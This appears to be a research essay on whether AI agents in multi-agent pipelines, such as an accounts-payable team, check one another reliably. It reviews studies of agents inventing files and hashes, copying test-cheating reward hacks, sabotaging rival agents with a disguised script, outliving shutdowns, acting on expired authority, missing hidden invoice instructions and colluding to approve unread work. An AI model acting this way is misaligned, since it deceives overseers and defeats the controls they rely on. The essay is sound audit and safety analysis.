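A chain of agents would be fairly safe if each one caught the previous agent's errors. Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, tested this with a planner that proposes an answer to a multiple-choice question, an executor that solves the question with that answer in view, and a critic that reviews or revises the result. Barrak ran eight combinations of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 673 questions and compared every agent's answer with the answer key. An agent "repairs" an error if it changes a wrong answer to a right one, and does "harm" if it does the reverse.

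In Barrak's study, repair rates run from 1.27% with Gemini as executor to 10.01% with Claude as executor, and harm rates run from 0.25% to 1.90%. The counts in the study's tables fit only if each rate is a share of all the exam-style questions, including those the previous agent answered correctly. The repair rates therefore understate the share of errors that later agents corrected, yet *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* cites the study as evidence that this share is small.

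On the exam-style questions, the planners gave 377 wrong answers in 2,104 runs, and 228 final answers were wrong, so the later agents removed a net 40% or so of the errors. They did about as well on programming questions, where errors fell from 46 to 28, but on logic questions they removed only about a tenth of 478 errors. If the accounts-payable reviewer performed like this, the control risk in the auditor's formula would be roughly 60% at the exam and programming rates and 90% at the logic rate.

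Even these figures may overstate what a reviewer agent can do. Barrak's executor could solve each question again from scratch, so some repairs may only show that a stronger model came later in the chain. But a reviewer can't work out by reasoning alone whether 1,200 cartons arrived, and has to look at the warehouse's record.

Agents seem reluctant to check one another's factual claims against the source. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 2,500 runs with recent models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6. It found no case in which an agent fetched a document or queried a source again to test another agent's factual claim, though agents did sometimes redo a calculation. One lead agent accepted text that another agent had quoted from websites and reported "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions" without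 opening any of the sites.

Even when agents noticed a contradiction, they often failed to resolve it. One shopping agent read a merchant's statement that an item would be back in stock in 18 days and a warehouse list showing units available. It noted the conflict and gave up on the purchase. Checks happened reliably only where the system forced them, for instance through a program that compared two results and rejected them if they differed too much.

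Unlike the agents in an accounts department, each agent in this study had private documents and worked for a different person or organisation. But their interests were aligned in about three quarters of the 488 scenarios, so distrust between rivals does not explain the results. Shekkizhar and colleagues used AI agents to label the traces and acknowledge that these agents may have missed some failures. The labelling agents could also have missed an occasional re-check.

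More capable models are better at spotting an unreliable agent. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent chose routes from the reports of four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so the agent could in principle identify the liar, but nobody had warned it that there was one. As the rate of lying increased, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%, while Claude Mythos 5's stayed near 85%.

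Agents also fail to pass on what they know. In another of Anthropic's experiments, groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as job candidates. The facts all four had favoured the wrong option, and the facts that favoured the right one were scattered among individual agents. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time, but groups of Mythos 5 agents did so about 85% of the time, and groups of other models 17% to 36%. In an accounts-payable team, the matcher might know that the warehouse sent half the cartons back but never tell the approver.

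### The contact list that never existed

The invented contact list in the AI Village shows what can happen when an unchecked claim enters a team's shared files. The fullest account is the *Season 2 Recap* by AI Digest, which runs the experiment. The agents' goal was to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. OpenAI's o3 was responsible for finding a venue, and had invented a budget and a phone before it made up the list. Claude 3.7 Sonnet created the empty file because it took o3's request to look up the list as an instruction to make one.

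During the four-day search that followed, the agents wrote the list into their long-term memories, so they began each new session believing it existed. According to AI Digest's timeline of the project, o3 reported SHA-256 hashes for files that did not exist. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, and auditors normally treat a matching one as good evidence that nobody has altered the file. An auditor who copied o3's hashes into a report without recomputing them would have recorded values that were also made up.

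The agents kept searching for the list even though people repeatedly told them it had never existed. Claude Opus 4 tried to rebuild the list from its mailbox and produced one containing the agents themselves and the project's helpdesk. By the time the agents gave up, each had lost more than eight hours.

AI Digest says the failure happened because o3 made things up more than the others, and the others tended to take claims at face value and store them. Having models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on the team did not prevent it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests labelling every shared file with its creator and the evidence behind it. Such labels would have distinguished an empty file Sonnet had just made from a real list it had found, but they would not have stopped o3 from inventing the list in the first place.

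### Failures of delegated authority

Sometimes the facts are right but the agent has no authority to act on them. Security specialists call a program a "confused deputy" when it uses its own permission on behalf of someone who lacks it. If the invoice matcher messages the payer "Settle this one today" and the payer sends the money, every access restriction has worked as designed, yet the matcher has in effect made a payment.

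According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, language models are especially prone to this because developers generally do not train them to question the authority of whoever sends an instruction. In a variant, an agent that is allowed to start other agents launches one with a permission that it lacks itself. The remedy is to narrow the permissions at each handover and to check authority again at every sensitive action. Checking only at the start of the task is not enough, because somebody may withdraw the permission partway through.

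Stopping an agent can leave its sub-agents running unsupervised. If the company switches off the orchestrator after noticing duplicate payments, for example, the sub-agents it started may continue preparing payments. The shutdown therefore has to pass down the delegation chain. As a backstop, the company can give every sub-agent a time limit and cap the number running at once. An auditor can look for this failure by checking for payments from the same chain after each shutdown.

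Instructions can also change when agents delegate tasks. In the runs that Shekkizhar and colleagues studied, agents dropped or loosened conditions such as price ceilings and approval requirements. Some acted on expired approvals. In one negotiation, an agent reported "Approved and filed", but its lead found no record of the approval.

An agent that checks work may have no power to stop it. In a software-release task, a security agent marked a malicious package "BLOCK", but the agent in charge of the release shipped it anyway. An auditor should find out whether a reviewer's objection in the payment software stops the payment or is only a message that the approver can ignore.

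Valid delegation chains can also conflict. Anthropic assigned three copies of the same model to rewrite one program, each in a different language, without telling them about one another. The agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down the competing work, and a Claude Opus 4.8 agent planned to disguise its script as a system health monitor. Most runs with the older models ended by force or never settled, while 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. An auditor who traced any one agent's instruction back to its source would have found proper authority for the task. The fault lay in issuing three incompatible instructions, though none of them authorized the sabotage.

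### How cheating spreads through a team

Reward hacking, such as StrongDM's agents writing code that only returned "true", can spread from one agent to another. The most detailed evidence comes from *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026). Vaid ran 17 experiments and preregistered the design, sample size and predictions of each. The experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting an agent again for each round it worked.

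Every agent received a programming problem with one faulty test. For example, if a program has to add two numbers and the test file gives the answer to 2 + 2 as 5, correct code fails the test. Agents were not allowed to bypass tests or write special cases for them, and any agent that could not complete the task was supposed to write "ABORT" and explain why. An honest agent either submitted correct code that failed the test or reported the fault. A cheating agent wrote a special case to pass the test, such as returning 5 when given 2 and 2.

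In the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of their colleagues' code from the previous round. In most of these experiments, software labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it did not. Because of the faulty test, the record listed honest code as rejected and cheating code as accepted.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything to copy. Vaid found that the difference came from one sentence telling the teams that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests. Single agents given this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents without it cheated in 4 of 68.

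Once an accepted cheat appeared in the record, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, and a single accepted cheat raised its cheating rate from 44% to 96%. GPT-4.1 cheated in 9% of cases without such an example and 86% with one, while GPT-5.6 Terra's rate went from 17% to 58%.

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when shown a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This does not show that a company can solve the problem by choosing an Anthropic model. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), by Hu and colleagues, found the opposite ranking with slightly older models, with Claude Opus 4.7 copying cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. It also found that teams can start sending more of their work to the agents that cheat.

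Cheating spread even when agents could see that the cheat had been caught. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat, nearly always marked as rejected, cheated themselves. In another experiment, Vaid added a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and that the cheating agent had received a penalty. Copying fell from 96% to 68%.

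Vaid's main explanation for the copying is that agents treat acceptance as permission, and some of them gave that as their reason. But a cheat also shows agents how to pass a test that no honest code can pass, whether it is labeled accepted or rejected. The high rate of copying after rejection suggests that seeing the method matters too. An auditor who posts a finding to a team's shared files with the offending code attached might therefore teach the cheat to agents that had not seen it. Vaid recommends that systems accept code only after it passes hidden tests. Nobody has yet tested whether deleting a rejected cheat from the record would stop the copying.

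A chat warning from an honest agent, naming the faulty test and the rule, worked well if it came early. After the warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record did not label the cheat, but 82% did when the record listed it as accepted. A second warning helped considerably. In teams with one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one and 2 after two.

**New tasks.** Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on their next problem, even when its record was empty. When the next problem came in the same conversation, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, 39% cheated if the predecessor had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if the predecessor's first record had been empty. Starting a new agent for each invoice would therefore probably remove most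 of a bad habit picked up on the previous one.

**Large networks.** Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours, and each network contained one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the honest agents posted warnings, the share cheating after three rounds was 12%. In these networks, the cheating did not carry over to the second problem, where none of 3,055 agents cheated.

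All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results are weak evidence of how often a first cheat arises in an ordinary company. About 80% of the agents ran on Luna, and Claude Opus 5.5 was the only Anthropic model. An accounts-payable team could face a similar situation if the software required a delivery number while the warehouse's system was down. One matcher might invent a number, and the payment would go through. The other matchers could then find the invented number in the shared case files, though it is unknown whether they would copy it.

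### Which failures show in the final output?

An auditor has to decide how much to rely on the finished work and how much on the traces, which take far longer to read. The table lists the main failures, starting with three that are visible in the finished work. Detecting the rest usually requires reading the traces.

| Failure | In the final output | In the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Missed requirement | A missing feature or a wrong amount | The handover where it disappeared |
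| Early error that nobody repaired | A wrong answer, if the reader knows the right one | The agent that introduced it |
| Cheating on a test | A special case in the code, behind a passing score | The colleague's cheat that the agent had seen |
| Skipped or superficial check | Nothing, if the work happens to be right | No sign that the reviewer opened the source |
| False claim that a file is missing | A plausible gap | No request to the agent that holds the file |
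| Borrowed or expired authority | An ordinary payment | The request and the approval behind it |
| Confidential information passed to another agent | Nothing | The message itself |
| Repeated steps or a pointless search | Nothing, or a late result | The wasted hours |

A good result can hide several of these problems at once. In one dispute that Shekkizhar and colleagues staged, a vendor's agent and a customer's agent filed matching settlements for $24,000, which passed all ten checks on the outcome. But the vendor's agent scored 4 out of 10 for its conduct because it had disclosed confidential details of the incident. In a milder example from the AI Village, 23 people came to the event, and none of them could have told from it that the organisers had spent four days looking for a list that did not exist.

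Detecting failures in the first group still requires a reader who can recognise them. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) examines 22 failures over eight weeks in a personal-assistant system that Wu owns and runs. In each case, the automated indicators stayed green for between 13 hours and 60 days while something was wrong. A person reading the output eventually caught about 70% of the failures. In one, a web server's error message got into the assistant's source material, and the model turned it into a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", which software that checked only whether the report had arrived would have missed.

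Wu's 70% leaves out failures that nobody noticed, so it does not show that reading output beats reading traces. It does suggest that a company loses a way to catch failures when no person reads the work. Wu used the assistant every day and could tell when its reports made no sense. In the accounts-payable team, the nearest equivalent is a supplier who notices a wrong payment, but one who has been overpaid may not report it.

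The automated checks can also fail silently. Wu found that 67 of the system's checks had been running empty commands for months, so they could not have detected anything. Wu now breaks the system on purpose to confirm that each check raises an alarm, and an outside auditor could ask to watch the company do the same.

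## Does approval by another agent count as an independent check?

The accounts-payable policy requires a reviewer agent to check every match before a different agent approves the payment. An auditor can rely on this formal segregation of duties only if the reviewer catches a good share of the faults that the matching agent misses. The two agents may miss the same faults, a problem called correlated error, often because they share a model, tools or instructions. Payment must also depend on the decision to approve or reject it, which some software does not ensure.

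### How often do two reviewers miss the same fault?

Let pA be the share of faulty invoices that the matcher misses and pB the share that the reviewer misses. The share that gets past both is

Pr(both miss) = pA·pB + ρ·√(pA(1 − pA)·pB(1 − pB))

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the two agents' misses are unrelated and 1 if they always miss the same faults.

If each agent misses 10% of faults, the formula for the share that both miss simplifies to 0.01 + 0.09ρ. That share is 1% when ρ is 0, about 5% when ρ is 0.44, and 10% when ρ is 1. Of 100 faulty invoices, the matcher lets ten through. An independent reviewer would catch nine of those ten, a reviewer with a correlation of 0.44 would catch about five, and a perfectly correlated one would catch none. The reviewer's own miss rate is 10% in all three cases, so testing the reviewer alone would not reveal the difference.

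An auditor can measure a particular pair of agents' joint miss rate by planting faulty invoices and counting how many get past both. This does not require knowing the correlation, ρ, which is more useful for comparing pairs or estimating what a third reviewer would add.

### Why nine reviewers can be worth two

If a company adds more reviewers and takes a vote, the effective number of independent reviewers is

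n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of reviewers and ρ is the average correlation between any two of them. The formula comes from survey sampling, where interviewing five members of one family gives less information than interviewing five strangers. Correlation makes the average of n verdicts less steady, multiplying its variance by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, and n_eff is the number of independent reviewers whose average would be equally steady. With nine reviewers and a correlation of 0.44, it is 9 ÷ 4.52, or about two. However many reviewers the company adds, the result never exceeds 1/ρ, which here is 2.3.

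*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this for nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, the models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Each pair already had labels from 100 people, and a model's answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority label.

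The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than the best single model (71.8%). In a simulation, the majority vote of nine independent voters with the same error rates was right about 94% of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time.

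Some of these errors are probably just disagreements about ambiguous sentences. But even on the pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were worth only 2.67 independent ones. Kohli estimates that ten people's labels were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent labels, depending on the dataset. The test did not involve auditing, and its models are well behind current ones.

A panel can still be better than its best member. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shopping, used 21 combinations of models and prompts as judges. Together they were worth about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel outperformed every individual judge. The average correlation between judges was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so a judge from a new family added more than another prompt for a model already on the panel.

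### Why agents from different companies fail together

Engineers who design backup systems have long dealt with this problem. A second pump does not help much in a power cut if both pumps run on the same supply. Engineers use the common-cause model, also called the beta-factor model, to separate such failures from unrelated ones. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) apply it to AI auditors in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*.

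With probability γ, something the reviewers share makes all of them miss a fault. Otherwise, each misses it independently with probability q. One reviewer's miss rate is therefore

p = γ + (1 − γ)q

and the probability that k reviewers all miss the fault is

γ + (1 − γ)qᵏ

The second term shrinks quickly as the company adds reviewers, but γ stays the same. The beta factor, β = γ/p, is the share of a reviewer's misses that come from shared causes. For agents, these causes could include the model, its training data, the software that fetches documents and the filters that screen their inputs. If a fraudster hides text in an invoice telling AI agents to approve payment, the text may well deceive both the matcher and a reviewer running on the same model.

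Ghanem and Al-Bander start from Kohli's finding that nine models were worth about two independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. That figure is inferred from a rounded result. Kohli measured 0.391 in the main test and 0.440 in another where models chose the better of two answers. With a miss rate of 10%, a correlation of 0.44 gives a γ of 4.6% and a β of 0.46. The expected β for electronic systems of diverse design is roughly 0.005 to 0.05 under IEC 61508, an international safety standard.

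If these figures applied to the accounts-payable team, at least 4.6% of faults would escape no matter how many reviewers were added. Reviewers can also fail together without sharing any component. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 programs that different people had written independently to the same specification. Ghanem and Al-Bander recount that the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. The year before, Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had explained that separate programs tend to fail on the same inputs because some inputs are harder than others.

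The two explanations have different implications for adding reviewers. Ghanem and Al-Bander compare the common-cause model with one in which faults vary in difficulty, following a criticism by Taiko Toeda, who replicated their calculations. Both models assume a 10% miss rate and the same correlation between any two agents.

| Agents that check | All miss, if independent | All miss, common cause | All miss, varying difficulty |
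|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 4.94% | 4.94% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 4.65% | 3.20% |
| 9 | Almost none | 4.64% | 0.94% |

The last two columns are identical for one and two agents, so testing agents in pairs cannot show which model is right. An auditor who wants to know whether a third reviewer would help has to test three together. Nobody has yet measured β for agents that audit other agents, and Ghanem and Al-Bander call their use of Kohli's figure a hypothesis.

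Better models do not necessarily make more varied errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models. When two models both answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one set of questions, compared with 33% for random guesses. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more on their errors, but so did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed.

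These percentages describe which wrong answer two models choose, not how often both are wrong, so they are not values of ρ. They still matter to an auditor because if the matcher and the reviewer work out the same wrong total for an invoice, the log will show one agent confirming the other. Kim and colleagues demonstrated this by using one model's answers to grade other models. The grader scored less accurate models too high, especially those from its own company, because it marked their shared mistakes as correct.

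The more recent *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) suggests that the problem persists. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though for 98.4% of questions at least one model was right. Both studies used exam-style questions, and Kim and colleagues also used ratings of job applicants, so neither is direct evidence about auditing.

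### Can agents tell good work from bad?

The evidence that most closely resembles an approval step comes from software. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, asked ten current models to accept or reject finished code. Each model reviewed 2,180 pieces without being told who had written them. Half of the pieces failed hidden tests, and each of those had a correct counterpart by the same author. The models could write and run their own tests.

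The models judged the code correctly 53% of the time, barely better than chance. The four Claude models, two GLM models and Kimi K3 accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code, while the three GPT models rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code. Each model accepted the correct version and rejected the wrong one in at most 19% of pairs.

An approval from such a reviewer barely lowers the chance that the code is wrong. Suppose that 10% of the code submitted for review is wrong. Claude Opus 5.5, the best reviewer in the study, accepted 77% of wrong code and rejected 7.8% of correct code, so about 8.5% of the code it approved would be wrong. GPT-6 Astra caught many more errors, but it rejected correct code about as often as wrong code, so about 9.7% of what it approved would be wrong.

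The test was hard because the agents that wrote the wrong code had already submitted it as finished. It is still the right test for an auditor, since a second check helps only with faults the first agent missed. Some of the "wrong" code may have failed for reasons the instructions did not make clear, because models wrote the instructions from the hidden tests and no person has reviewed them.

Other results are more encouraging. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested whether review agents could find bugs that people had identified in real projects. The best agent, running on Claude Opus 5, found 79.6% of the bugs caught before the code was merged and 64.2% of those found afterwards. It could make five comments on each change, so some of its comments could be false alarms. Performance fell by up to 25.5% on one company's private code, and agents did worse on large,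 mixed changes. The benchmark also leaves out bugs that nobody has found.

Vaid's AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, which shows that agents can be reliable when the fault is plainly visible in the work. A reviewer in the accounts-payable team might therefore easily catch a wrong price but miss a subtle problem with the terms of a contract. An auditor should plant both kinds of fault and report the results separately.

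### Self-preference and conformity

An agent may also be too lenient towards work by its own model. In Cuadron and Gupta's test, the GPT reviewers accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong code and 37% to 52% of other models' wrong code. They were also less likely to reject their own correct code than other models' correct code. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own wrong code and 75% of other models'. For four of the ten reviewers, the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance.

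Self-preference also appears in some studies outside software. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) studied models that handle both images and text and found that every one scored its own output too highly, though GPT-4o did so less than most. It also found signs that Qwen models favoured one another. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) re-analysed data on whether models prefer text written by AI and found no detectable extra preference for a model's own text. These studies are about judging content, and none tested whether an agent would approve a colleague's payment.

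Conformity is a different problem, in which a reviewer accepts a conclusion because another agent has already reached it. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) describes an earlier pilot with a worker, a verifier and a director, in which the later agents could see the earlier conclusions and produced only "sycophantic confirmation". This is weak evidence, and Song declines to rely on that earlier work's conclusions. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) cites a similar case from chip design, where a second agent accepted the first one's errors. The paper attributes this to the agents' shared training rather than to deference, but an outside observer would have difficulty telling which was the cause.

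An auditor could test whether a reviewer approves a faulty invoice because it defers to the matcher or because it can't detect the fault itself. The auditor would give the reviewer the same invoice twice, in fresh sessions, once with the matcher's report of a match and once without it. If the reviewer objects only when the report is withheld, it is deferring to the matcher. If it misses the fault both times, hiding the report will not help.

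### Does an approval correspond to anything?

An auditor has to find out whether the reviewer's judgement is good, whether an entry marked "approved" refers to real work, and whether the decision controls what happens next. Two studies from 2026 looked at the last two questions directly.

Lei and Lei (2026), in *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, re-checked ten announcements of code fixes on AITRAP, a live platform used by 19 agents. The account that made the announcements had also approved its own fixes, so this was self-approval, not review by a colleague. Lei and Lei found the described fix in the named file in six cases, in a different file in two, and in a different directory in one. In the last case, they first found that the code was absent but could not reproduce that finding.

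Lei and Lei sensibly conclude that nobody should trust an agent's announcement of a fix without checking it, but their study did not clearly show that any fix was missing. They call the announcing account an agent but disclose that one of them operates it. They did the checking themselves and did not run the code. The study covers only ten cases, so it gives little idea of how often agents make false claims.

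If the reviewer's approval of the carton payment cites a purchase order, the auditor should open that order and check that it covers the payment. An approval that cites the wrong order is not evidence that the reviewer read the right one, even if the right one exists and matches the invoice.

Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, tested whether approved actions happen and rejected ones do not. They ran each case twice from the same starting point, once with an approval and once with a rejection, and examined the resulting records without relying on the agent's report. The decisions represented a human supervisor's, but an approver agent's decisions would pass through similar software.

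Across 300 retail cases, the three models completed 293 of the approved actions and carried out none of the 300 rejected ones. The surrounding software was less reliable. CrewAI, a framework for building agent teams, saved users' approvals but failed to carry out 336 of 672 approved actions after a pause. Changing how it resumed work fixed all 336 failures. In Google's framework, when a user approved two cancellations in one reply, only one went ahead.

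Software can also act on an approval that no longer applies. In one banking test, a user approved a transfer on the condition that a minimum balance remained. Another payment then brought the balance too low, and in all four trials the software made the transfer anyway. In four more trials, it made a transfer after the user had withdrawn the approval.

Deng and colleagues also examined public workflows for n8n, a tool for automating business processes. Of the 59 they could compare, four carried out the action after a rejection. Three of these did not check the reviewer's decision. One sent a reply to a customer, one queued a video for production and one published a social media post. The fourth followed the correct path for rejections but recorded the item as "Approved". All four had a visible approval step, so an auditor who inspected only the design could have concluded that the control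 was in place.

Deng and colleagues chose cases that were likely to reveal problems, so the failure rates do not describe ordinary businesses. But auditors can easily use the same method. They can submit two identical test invoices, have the approver reject one and approve the other, and check with the bank which one was paid. They should also withdraw an approval before payment and change a condition the approval depended on, such as the remaining budget.

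### What would make the check more independent?

A company could run the reviewer on a model from a different vendor. This helps somewhat, but probably less than one would expect. In Kohli's test, pairs of models from different families were almost as correlated (0.389) as pairs from the same family (about 0.44), and the most correlated pair was Claude and Gemini, at 0.603.

Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) written by Claude Opus 4.6. One review by the same model and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the errors (56.7%), compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the original model. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the improvement may have come from GPT-5.4 being a stronger reviewer rather than from using a different model. The study is small, and Song did not manually check the software that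 decided whether a reviewer had found an error.

Using a reviewer from a different vendor can make the work worse. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one model wrote programs for 116 tasks and another corrected them without running them. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude Opus 4.7's programs, the share that worked fell from 91.4% to 82.8%. When Claude reviewed GPT-5.5's programs, the share rose from 71.6% to 89.7%, compared with 84.5% when GPT-5.5 reviewed its own. A company should therefore test the pair of models it plans to use, with each in its planned role. It should also let the reviewer object to work but not change it, so that a mistaken reviewer cannot spoil correct work.

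*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents can replace human reviewers and recommends requiring several agents, possibly on different models, to agree before a change goes ahead. Unanimity is stricter than a majority vote, but Kohli's models were wrong 9.1% of the time when they all agreed. If the reviewers were as strict as the GPT models in Cuadron and Gupta's test, requiring unanimity could also block most correct work.

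Changing vendors also leaves the rest of the system unchanged. If the matcher and the reviewer fetch delivery records through the same software, and it cuts off long records, both will miss a return listed on the last page. Any error in the company's instructions will also affect both.

**Blind review** hides the author's identity, the earlier verdict or both. Hiding the author may help, since *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that verdicts were biased in both directions when work was labelled as the judge's own or as another's. But in Cuadron and Gupta's test, the GPT models favoured their own code even though the reviewers were not told who had written it. They may have recognised the style, or shared the misunderstanding that produced the fault.

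Hiding the earlier verdict should keep the reviewer from deferring to it, but does not make the reviewer better able to see the fault. In Song's experiment, starting a fresh session without the original conversation raised a combined score for finding errors and avoiding false alarms only from 27.1% to 28.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A reviewer checking an invoice also has to see the purchase order and the delivery record, so the company cannot hide everything the two agents have in common.

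**Fixed rule checks** do not use the model that the agents share, which is why *The Specification as Quality Gate* recommends them. A short program can compare the bank account on every invoice with the supplier register and stop the payment if they differ. It makes the same comparison each time, and hidden text in the invoice cannot change that.

Such a program checks only the rules someone thought to write. If the finance director forgets that suppliers can change banks by letter, the program and the agents may rely on the same outdated register. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that whoever writes the check and whoever configures the agents can share the same mistaken specification, which no inventory of software components would reveal. The program also depends on the data it receives, so it should read the register and the bank's records directly rather than through the agents' tools.

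The company should not let the agents write these checks unsupervised. When Cuadron and Gupta had four models write tests from the instructions alone, only 30% to 56% of the test suites accepted a correct program written by people. A check from outside the team is more useful. When agents learned from an external test that their work had failed and got one attempt to fix it, the share of 20-step projects they completed rose from 51% to 59% on average. However, the repairs also made agents more likely to break something that had worked before.

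In **human re-performance**, a person redoes the check from the original documents. A person does not share the agents' model, and may notice that the company has no use for 1,200 cartons even though every document matches. Of the four remedies, this gives the auditor the strongest evidence, but only if the person works from the documents before seeing the agents' conclusion, rather than just reading the reviewer's report and agreeing with it.

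People may also struggle with the same cases that agents find hard. Time is the larger difficulty, because reviewing 10,000 payments a month at five minutes each would take more than 800 hours. False documents, such as a forged delivery record, would probably deceive a human reviewer as well as the agents, so for at least some payments the reviewer has to ask the warehouse whether the cartons arrived.

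## Do agents collude or report one another, and can an outsider tell?

When a matcher agent passes a false invoice and a reviewer agent then approves it, an auditor cannot tell from the payment alone why both let it through. They may have missed the same fault (correlated error), or the reviewer may have copied a bad habit from a colleague (imitation). They may also have colluded, which means coordinating toward an aim that conflicts with the team's assigned task. The auditor needs to know which happened because a reviewer on a different model may catch what the old one missed, but a colluding matcher may collude with the new reviewer too.

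### Telling collusion from error and imitation

An auditor who can rerun the agents can change the information they have about each other and see whether the fault persists. Agents' behavior varies from run to run, so each test needs many repetitions.

| Explanation | What the auditor changes | What happens to the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated error | Runs each agent alone, in a fresh session | Both agents still miss it |
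| Imitation | Removes the colleague's bad example from the shared files | It becomes rarer, and returns with the example |
| Collusion | Closes the agents' private channel or replaces one of them | It becomes rarer, even if the bad examples stay in the files |

Correlated behaviour can look like a conspiracy. *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) models two competing sellers that use the same pretrained LLM to set prices. The LLM's bias can lead both sellers to collusive prices without an agreement, so an investigator could search their messages for one and find nothing.

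Imitation is easier to isolate because researchers can script the bad example. Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, gave 420 teams of three agents programming tasks that no honest code could pass. A scripted fourth agent announced that it had cheated, announced that it had reported the problem honestly, or stayed silent. The real agents cheated in 66.2% of cases after the bad example, 55.7% after the good one and 62.9% after silence. The researchers assigned the scripted agent's behavior at random, so the differences come from what it said.

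The bad example had a much weaker effect than Vaid found among agents that could read a colleague's cheating code. Each of Ozer and colleagues' agents had a different task, so there was no code to copy, and the message affected only models that otherwise cheated some of the time. The agents' explanations also showed imitation. Among agents that cheated, 13.7% called cheating normal after the scripted agent had done so, compared with 3.4% when it had said nothing. An auditor who finds the same excuse in several agents' reports should look for its source.

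### When two agents stop checking each other

Some cases fall between a learned habit and collusion. In *PROVE*, Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied a game in which two agents each complete a task and then judge the other's work, ten times in a row. An agent may accept work only after reading its partner's complete log. The logs run to thousands of characters, but the agents can exchange only about a thousand, so the rules require them to reject the work.

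The points, however, reward accepting work unread. An agent earns 10 points when its verdict matches whether the work was really correct. Partners were right about 87% of the time, so accepting unread work earned 8.7 points on average and rejecting it earned 1.3. Pairs running on the model Qwen3.6-27B never accepted unread work in the first round, but over ten rounds both agents did so 65% of the time. With Claude Opus 4.6 the figure was 82%. Before they started accepting unread work, agents usually wrote themselves a private note that loosened the rule.

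A fine for approving bad work does not easily fix this. Suppose a right verdict earns one point and a wrong one costs one point, and the company adds an extra fine λ for accepting work that turns out to be wrong. Rejecting unread work pays better only if

λ > (4p − 2) / (1 − p)

The fine must exceed about 11 points at p = 0.87 and 36 points at p = 0.95. A more reliable matcher gives the reviewer a stronger incentive to approve its work without checking it.

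Luo and colleagues call this behaviour collusion, but each agent could have learned it without any agreement. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) tested what keeps it going by saving pairs of agents once they had settled into it, then changing one thing at a time. Cahyono stopped the points and replaced one agent with a fresh copy. The remaining agent still accepted unread work in 56% to 99% of its verdicts, depending on the model, while the newcomer never did. The habit therefore did not depend on the pair staying together. However, some pairs had made an explicit agreement in their messages, and they continued just as persistently when the points stopped.

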